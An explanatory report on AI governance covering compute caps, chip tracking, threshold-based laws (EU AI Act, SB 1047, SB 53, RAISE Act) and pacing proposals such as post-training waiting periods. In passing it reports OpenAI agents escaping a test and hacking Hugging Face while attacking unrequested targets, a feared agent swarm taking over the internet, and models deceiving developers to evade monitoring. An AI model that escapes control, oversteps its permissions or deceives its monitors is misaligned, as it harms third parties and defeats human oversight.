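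The highest estimate, by Aaron Scher, is for "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. Part of that fall probably comes from imitation, such as training a small model on a larger one's answers. If every developer obeyed a cap, nobody could build the larger model to imitate, and new abilities might first appear at one of the slower estimated rates. This favours caps, provided they apply everywhere.

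Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the rate may be higher than outsiders had thought. If they assumed that recent models took more compute than they did, they attributed to hardware some of the gains that came from better methods. The correction would be small if they had overestimated the compute used for older models by as much.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the *transformer* design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at threefold a year. A regulator who lowered a cap on a steady schedule would have little warning of the next such jump.

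On the other hand, a gain measured in large runs may not carry over to small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Many real innovations follow this pattern. The table may therefore overstate how soon a dangerous ability becomes available in very small runs. It is probably more reliable for the drop from 10^27 to 10^26, the range where companies are working now.

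A training cap also doesn't limit some sources of capability. Developers can let a finished model work longer on each problem, which improves its answers and uses no training compute. They can also run thousands of small experiments, each far below the cap, to find better methods. Kaplan describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but a cap on the size of one run doesn't limit the total compute a company may use. A company barred from training larger models could use the chips this frees up to search for better methods, which would weaken the cap.

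### What a fixed cap still prevents

At any given moment, though, a cap prevents companies from combining the newest methods with the most hardware. The size of this benefit depends on how fast training runs would otherwise have grown.

The cap has more effect if the largest runs have already reached 10^27 and would otherwise grow fourfold a year, the rate in an older forecast by Epoch AI. If efficiency again improves sixfold a year, the effective compute of the largest run grows 24-fold a year without a cap and sixfold with one. After three years, the largest permitted run would have 216 times the effective compute of a 10^27 run today, compared with nearly 14,000 times without the cap.

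By the same numbers, if a dangerous ability would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, ten times the cap, developers would reach it in about nine months without a cap and about fifteen months with one, a delay of nearly seven months. For an ability that would take 10^29 FLOP, the delay is about thirteen months. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the delay for the first ability grows to fourteen months, and if efficiency improves sixtyfold a year, the delay shrinks to less than two.

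A seven-month delay is worth having if, for example, safety researchers use it to test the strongest permitted models or a government uses it to pass a law it has already drafted. Seven months would not be long enough to settle whether anyone can control a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

The assumption of fourfold growth may also be too high. Under the old forecast, the top models would have passed 10^26 in 2024 and 10^27 by 2026. The first known model above 10^26 came slightly later than forecast, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models remained below that level. The cap prevents less if companies would not have trained much larger models anyway.

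A fixed cap is more useful against a sudden leap in compute, which is a narrower aim than preventing superintelligence. A government or a very rich company might decide to put a hundred times the usual compute into one run, perhaps just after discovering a better method. Nobody has experience with such a model, and tests on smaller models might reveal little about what it could do. Even a high cap, such as 10^27 operations, would forbid that run, and it would not restrict cautious developers until their own projects grew to that size.

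### Keeping the cap tight

Governments could keep lowering the cap as methods improve. If methods improved sixfold a year, holding the permitted level of capability constant would mean cutting a cap of 10^27 operations to 4.6 × 10^24 within three years. Companies could still train models as capable as their existing ones, using fewer operations, but they would lose the improvements they had expected. The rule would also cover far more developers than before, because many can afford a run of 10^25 operations and very few can afford one of 10^27. After about four years, the cap would be as strict as the one Scher and colleagues proposed.

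Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a standing panel of experts choose each new cap, with regulators free to act quickly, as the European Commission already may with the compute threshold in EU law. The panel would give new models a broad set of tests. When a model matched the previous best with less compute, the panel would lower the cap, so it would always be reacting to a model that somebody had already trained. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider such tests good enough for adjusting the cap, but they do not trust them as the main limit, because testers can't look for dangers that nobody has thought of.

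A schedule written into the treaty would avoid this lag, but the drafters would have to guess how fast to lower the cap. If they lowered it threefold a year and methods improved sixfold, the permitted capability, measured in compute, would double every year. Developers would have to go back to models twenty times weaker each year, by the same measure, if the cap fell sixtyfold and methods improved threefold.

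Politics could also block changes to the cap. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the cap immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, either the United States or China could veto the change. A country whose companies were about to benefit from a looser cap would have a strong reason to veto a tighter one.

*Restricting research* would address the cause of the loosening. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Under the draft treaty, an international office would classify sensitive work as either prohibited or controlled, and researchers could continue controlled work under supervision. The restrictions would cover work on general models and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

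A rule about model training would therefore also hurt chip designers and everyone who would have bought their more efficient chips for permitted uses. Universities could not freely publish or teach prohibited methods. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent. It made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory, and courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Machine learning has many more practitioners and ordinary uses than bomb design did in 1946, so a similar rule would interfere with much more legitimate work.

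*Monitoring chips* lets governments check whether anyone is breaking the cap. Each country would have to list all its sizeable groups of AI chips and bring them into declared facilities within 120 days, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would try to distinguish training from the ordinary use of finished models, which is possible partly because training requires much faster connections between chips. A facility with slow connections can run finished models but can't easily train a large one. If inspectors could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

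Lowering the cap makes this work harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, detecting unregistered capacity will be the first task to become impracticable, because smaller facilities are harder to find. Restricting research would slow the fall in compute requirements, so the three remedies depend on one another. If a government takes only the easiest step, writing a high cap into law, the limit will loosen every year and the government will have no way to check compliance.

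### Tracking chips before anyone needs to

Barnett proposes tracking chips first, so that governments could quickly impose a strict cap if they later decided that AI had become too dangerous.

His reasoning depends on which losses governments could reverse. He thinks a refusal to accept inspections could be reversed, since leaders may change their minds when they are frightened enough. Chips that have spread to thousands of owners would be hard to bring back under control, and he considers it almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model.

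The supply chain makes chips easier to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government can track new chips far more easily from a few factories than after they have been sold. If every new chip goes into a registered facility, officials have to search for old ones only once.

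Recent sales figures support Barnett on timing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that continues, each year of delay leaves about 2.5 times as much untracked computing power to look for. If tracking began today, then after one year the chips sold before it began would make up about 40 percent of all the capacity ever sold, and after two years about 16 percent. Many of the oldest would also be wearing out, since AI chips typically last only a few years.

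Scher and colleagues point out, however, that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their percentage of the total. A small share of a very large total might still be enough to train a dangerous model, particularly after methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing a chip's owner is not the same as knowing its location, but this is a good start for researchers who work mostly from public sources and lack governments' legal powers.

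Barnett may be too optimistic in expecting his proposals to cost relatively little. He wants new chips to verify their location before running, using a mechanism the owner cannot turn off. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases, so they would have to rent computing power from large cloud companies. This would burden a university that wants to keep patient records on its own machines, and it would give cloud companies customers who had no alternative. He would also restrict exports of chip-making equipment, which would reduce its makers' sales and may encourage China to build a separate supply chain that nobody else can inspect.

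The programme would have to cover far more than the famous laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs systems that recommend videos and products. The owners of that compute would have to register chips they never planned to use for frontier training. But registering a chip is much less burdensome than giving up the right to use it, and companies would keep all the income from their existing models. The expense is small compared with that of the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill.

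The chip technology may not be ready in time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, although less secure versions might be available within months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, one that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need 2.8 × 10^25 after two years and only about 1.3 × 10^23 after five. Governments would do better to start with sales records and declarations and improve the hardware later than to wait for a perfect chip.

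Anthropic's announcement that it has met its threshold for automated research raises a harder problem for Barnett's programme, which he designed mainly for a world in which governments can still stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. If models can already do much of the work of AI researchers, restricting human researchers becomes far less effective. A register of chips would still help, because the models need hardware to run, but it would have to cover much smaller groups of chips.

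Tracking also does nothing to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett would restrict research only once governments had decided to hold AI back. This keeps the burden of his programme low, but the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling in the meantime. He concedes that if one consumer chip ever became enough to train such a model, governments could probably no longer control AI through its hardware.

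## Compute thresholds that trigger legal duties

Governments have been more willing to attach duties to large training runs than to ban them. A developer that crosses a compute threshold may have to notify an official, publish a safety plan or report accidents. Complying takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but the developer can still train the model, which a cap on compute would prevent.

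Lawmakers liked compute as a trigger because developers can estimate it in advance and a high threshold exempts most of the industry. Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies worldwide.

### Washington's reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, more than any model then known had used in training. A company planning a training run above the threshold had to tell the federal government, describe how it would protect the model from theft and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order set no safety standard for models to meet, so a company could lawfully continue after reporting alarming test results.

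Belfield hoped in 2024 that notification would grow into a compulsory risk assessment before each run, and eventually into a requirement for official permission, like the one for rocket launches. But President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, just as models were beginning to reach its compute threshold. A month later xAI released Grok-3, which had passed it. Companies may still have filed some reports before the order was revoked, because it also covered planned runs. A second federal rule, on exports, used the same threshold to define "controlled models", as Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

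### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded the 10^26 compute threshold and cost at least $100 million to train. It required much more than reporting. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, be able to shut a model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. They would have been barred from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them, and large computing centres would have had to check who their biggest customers were.

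The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum fine at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations. That comes to $10 million and then $30 million for the cheapest model covered, or $100 million and then $300 million for a billion-dollar model. However, *Guide to SB 1047*, from the blog thezvi, explains that the state could fine a careless developer only if the carelessness led to serious harm. Otherwise, the state could only ask a court to order a change.

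Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the trigger. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading, but agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

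The point about small models was good, but it was a reason to widen the law, which would have burdened more companies. Newsom did not propose another trigger.

### The European presumption

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act of 2024, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more compute than that. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then try to show that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the case, but evidence about the model can still change the outcome.

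Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also reduce the risks they find, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to enforce them from August 2026.

### What SB 53 left out

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed a second bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) changed the list of duties but kept the 10^26 threshold that Newsom had criticised. It also concentrates on the largest models, so his warning about a false sense of security applies equally to it.

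SB 53 places its main duties on developers that passed the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and secures unreleased models. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. SB 53 is one of the few laws that apply to a model before its release.

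A developer that passes the compute threshold but falls below the revenue threshold only has to produce a short factual report on each model, report serious incidents, make honest statements about risk, and protect whistleblowers. The state's fines for breaking the transparency rules do not apply to it.

SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, undergo audits or check their customers. It also does not create a new board or ban the release of dangerous models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a report by Winshell (2025), attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, amendments made before the bill passed also narrowed several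 kinds of reportable incident to those that hurt someone.

That last change soon looked unwise, because in 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody could easily fall outside both rules.

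The legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 probably restricts them less than it appears to. It does make their promises enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. But it doesn't punish a company for writing a weak framework, or for weakening a strong one if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic was therefore free to drop its promise to pause, provided it did so openly.

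### New York and Illinois follow

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A negotiated amendment in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

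New York's duties now largely copy California's, with some additions. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. As amended, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large developer from building or operating a frontier model in the state until it files a statement of who owns the company and whom officials can contact. Large developers also share the cost of a new supervisory office, which can add reporting rules.

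Illinois restored one of the requirements that California had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2028 large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings.

| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | Further test | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
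|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 | None | None in the order | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | $100 million training cost | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | Vetoed September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the main duties | $1 million per violation | In force |
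| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the main duties | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the main duties | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The state laws may not last. A 2025 presidential order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

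Supporters defend the light duties as a way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

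But the companies write most of this evidence themselves. Moses (2026) objects in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that their risk reports leave out important information, and that no California law sets a standard a frontier model must meet before release. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report supports the complaint about missing information. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. SB 1047 had contained versions of mandatory verification and kill switches.

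### What compliance costs, and for whom

Good figures for the cost of compliance are scarce. Belfield expected it to be a small fraction of development spending, but that was a judgement he made before any of the state laws passed. A rough calculation suggests that he was right about these laws. If a developer needed twenty extra people, at $400,000 each a year, to write the documents and run the assessments behind them, the annual cost would be $8 million. That is 1.6 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.04 percent for one with revenue of $20 billion. Most large developers already employ people to do this work. Illinois's audits will add to the cost, but a company can probably satisfy all three states by using one framework and meeting the shortest reporting deadline.

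The number of models above a fixed threshold will probably grow quickly. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. These forecasts may be too high if developers continue to get better results from smaller training runs. Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either cope with many more models or raise the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The number of models covered would be fairly steady, at about fifteen a year.

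Growth in the number of models matters less where a revenue test exempts small companies from the main duties. There is no official count of covered companies yet, but New York's new office must publish a list of the large developers that file statements, so a count should be available in 2027.

### When leading models fall below the line

Raising the threshold would reduce the paperwork, but it may already be too high to cover some models. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Whether the state laws cover those models depends on how the laws count compute.

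All three states define the total in nearly the same words. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If the company then trains the same model with another 2 × 10^25 to make the next version, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model. If it trains the next version from scratch, the count restarts at zero.

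Kaplan's totals fall below the threshold even with reinforcement learning included. Anthropic has not made clear whether any of these models were built from earlier ones whose compute the law would add. Most of them probably fall below 10^26 under the legal rule, but an official would need the company's training records to be sure.

The rule is vaguer about *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model is not a modified version of the large one, so the state laws do not clearly count the compute used to train the large one. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the amendment removed this provision. The European rules are broader and count the compute used to generate artificial training data. None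 of the state laws seems to cover a start-up that downloads a giant model and adjusts it slightly, because a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold.

Anthropic is much less likely to escape these legal duties than its individual models are, because a single training run above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, even if the run has only begun. If Nesov's guesses are right, Anthropic's largest models have already exceeded that threshold, and the run it has postponed until January would exceed it by a wide margin.

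However, most of the duties apply only to frontier models. A company could have to publish a risk summary for last year's model, which took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but not for a better one this year that took 9 × 10^25. It also would not have to report an accident involving the newer model. California's whistleblower rules are an exception because they protect safety staff who warn about a frontier developer's general-purpose models of any size. Anthropic publishes risk assessments anyway, and its models above 10^25 FLOP are still subject to the European duties. The gap would matter most with a company that discloses only what the law requires.

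Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP will also soon be outdated. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train when Newsom signed SB 53 will take less than 10^25 about fifteen months later, around the end of 2026.

The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to issue new thresholds by January 2027, according to Inside Global Tech, but under SB 53 California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would cover most of the models whose coverage is now in doubt, and the revenue test would still spare small developers the main duties. That makes it an easy fix, although legislators would have to repeat it every year or two.

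### Other ways to decide who is covered

Newsom seemed to want lawmakers to measure *capability* when he asked for attention to a system's actual risks. Using capability as the main trigger would bring back the ambiguous test results that troubled Anthropic, and a company might learn of its duties only after training. Capability works better as a second step, as in SB 53. Compute determines which companies must write a framework, and those companies must then define in it the abilities that call for stronger precautions.

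SB 1047, New York's original act and another bill before the Illinois General Assembly used *spending* thresholds. The Illinois bill would have covered anyone who trained a model with $100 million of compute at market prices. Accountants can check spending more easily than engineers can reconstruct a training run. But a threshold based on the cost of one model loosens even faster than a compute threshold, because cheaper chips weaken it as well as better methods. New York's original test avoided part of this problem by adding up a developer's spending on all its frontier models, so developers could not avoid the threshold by splitting the work into several runs.

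*Company size* already decides who bears the main duties in three states, but only after a model has passed the compute threshold. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), arguing that the law should regulate the company instead of the model. A large developer would then owe the same duties for a model of 9 × 10^25 FLOP as for one of 2 × 10^26. California's Department of Technology must look for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a company know in advance whether the law covers it, and revenue meets all three criteria better than compute does.

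Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though, when a laboratory is funded by investors. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing could train the world's most capable model, and all three states would require little more from it than a short factual report and notice of any serious incident. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested looking at a company's annual spending on AI research, which would bring such a start-up under the rules.

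## Waiting periods and other limits on the pace of development

California's SB 53 makes large developers summarise the risks of the models they use internally, but it doesn't limit that use. A developer can start using a new model to help build its successor the day training ends. In autumn 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI each proposed ways to slow this cycle down. People in the industry call the idea *pacing*, which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AI above a stated level of capability arrives.

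Pacing sounds milder than a pause, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it would involve. Supporters can therefore claim benefits it would never deliver, and opponents can accuse them of wanting things they don't want. The waiting period is one of the few versions that specifies a number.

### From an essay to a 14-day trial

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the whole internet through a network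 of hijacked computers.

As a first step, Amodei wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic agreed to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states to the extent that it could be verified. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Like the defenders of if-then commitments, Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have come too early to be useful.

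In November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law, including compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. The most specific was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei did not want to forbid all use of AI in AI research, since companies have for years used models for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data. The wait would draw a line somewhere between such uses and the dangerous extreme, where models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

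Anthropic adopted a much shorter waiting period on its own, as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, links the difference between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors. Anthropic had listed its shares that month, and they had since fallen below the initial price. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

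Anthropic also postponed the start of *pretraining* for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei promised to extend the delay if safety and security work had not progressed enough by January, and said that no incident had prompted it.

### How a wait slows the loop

In a hypothetical example, a developer's current model lets its researchers work at twice their unaided pace, and its next model would raise that to two and a half times. Without a rule, the researchers switch to the new model at once. Under a 14-day wait, they keep using the old one and complete 28 days' worth of unaided research in that time instead of 35. The wait therefore sets them back by 2.8 days, the time they need to make up the missing seven days' worth at their new speed.

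If the next model would have raised their pace to four times normal, the same wait would set them back by a week. In general, a wait of L days sets research back by L × (1 − a/b) days, where a is the pace of research with the old model and b is the pace with the new one. These setbacks add up over successive generations of models.

A wait therefore slows a developer little while each model is only slightly better than the last, but more once the improvements become large. It also has more effect when new models arrive faster. Under a 60-day wait, a developer that trains a frontier model every six months would do without its newest model for about a third of the time. One that trained a new model every 60 days would never get to use its newest one for this research. Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from accelerating out of control,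 is fair.

Anthropic can still do almost everything else during the 14-day wait. It can test the new model, sell it, and use it to look for security holes or study alignment. Its researchers can keep improving AI with the previous model and train the next one. Testers also get two weeks to find out whether the new model is dishonest before it has influenced its successor, which may be as valuable as the delay.

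Two gaps could weaken a legal version. First, the rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer might release many small improvements and argue that none was significant. Second, the wait might bind only the developer and not its customers. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish waits that cover only a developer's internal use from waits that cover everyone, and Anthropic's pledge is the first kind. If Anthropic sold a new model on the first day, a rival could use it for its own research while Anthropic waited.

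### How much time the waits would buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of these proposals on two milestones, using the AI Futures Project's model of how research accelerates as AI does more of it. The first milestone is the full automation of AI research, which the project places roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. The second is the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence.

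| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-to-90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The later delays are longer than a single waiting period because several generations of models each go through one. They are still modest because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind.

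Lifland assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, and called these assumptions generous. The figures for the 14-day wait apply only if it stays in place throughout the acceleration. All of Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions.

The forecast behind these limits is also uncertain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the full automation of AI research in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They relied partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

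ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the model to test one assumption, the speed at which AI learns to judge whether a gain in an experiment will matter in real use. At the AI Futures Project's rate, the variant put the automation of nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. At a much slower rate, the date moved to February 2029. That is a difference of 20 months, several times any delay in the table. If AI does improve more slowly, a two-month-old model will also be closer to the newest one, and the same wait will buy less time.

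Lifland estimates that Anthropic's postponement of a pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, far less than the waits do. Lifland suspects that this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research, so it can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. Amodei said the postponement had helped Anthropic move people into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If that is right, the six-week postponement was more useful than Lifland's estimate suggests, because the estimate covers only capabilities.

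Gould and Bostock point out that neither wait would produce a delay close to the "extra year or two" in Amodei's September essay. In their results, a 60-day wait produces about two days of delay for each day of waiting. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. The agency in Amodei's plan could impose a six-month wait, but developers would find it much harder to accept than a 60-day one.

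### Why not stop?

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a model that Anthropic can no longer stop, and nobody makes any progress during the waits, the policy adds 6 × 14 = 84 days before a catastrophe that Häggström considers likely. He suspects that six generations is an overestimate. The second assumption also overstates the delay, because researchers will keep working with the older model. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half of Häggström's figure.

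Häggström would gladly take three extra months of life if the only alternative were full speed, but he says Anthropic could also give up trying to build such a system. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He also objects that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks people on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever their rivals do.

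Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts the third reason more than he argues for it, and that he has to, because Anthropic's whole strategy depends on it.

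Lifland's position is closer to Häggström's. He does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, and thinks the work needs many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

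Much of this disagreement depends on how long the safety work will take. A few months could determine whether researchers finish in time if they are close to solving the main problems. But if they need a decade, a wait of 84 or 126 days makes little difference, and the better argument for a short wait is that companies learn how to operate one. Lifland gives Anthropic credit for that.

### A shared limit on pretraining loss

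OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on a model's pretraining loss, which developers can measure. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. Its *loss*, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In natural logarithms, the loss would be 0.69 if p were always one half, and zero for a perfect predictor.

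OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code, even though the figures show competitors where it stands. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once models reach a loss of between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which ones. OpenAI would cross that interval in about seven weeks at the new rate, compared with eleven months at the old one.

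Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on loss "and other measurements", and not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The commitment would have the same if-then form as Anthropic's, but the whole industry would share the trigger.

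A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a cap on training compute, because algorithmic progress does not loosen it. A developer that reaches the loss limit with a tenth of the compute still has to stop. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought loss was a much better basis for a limit than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

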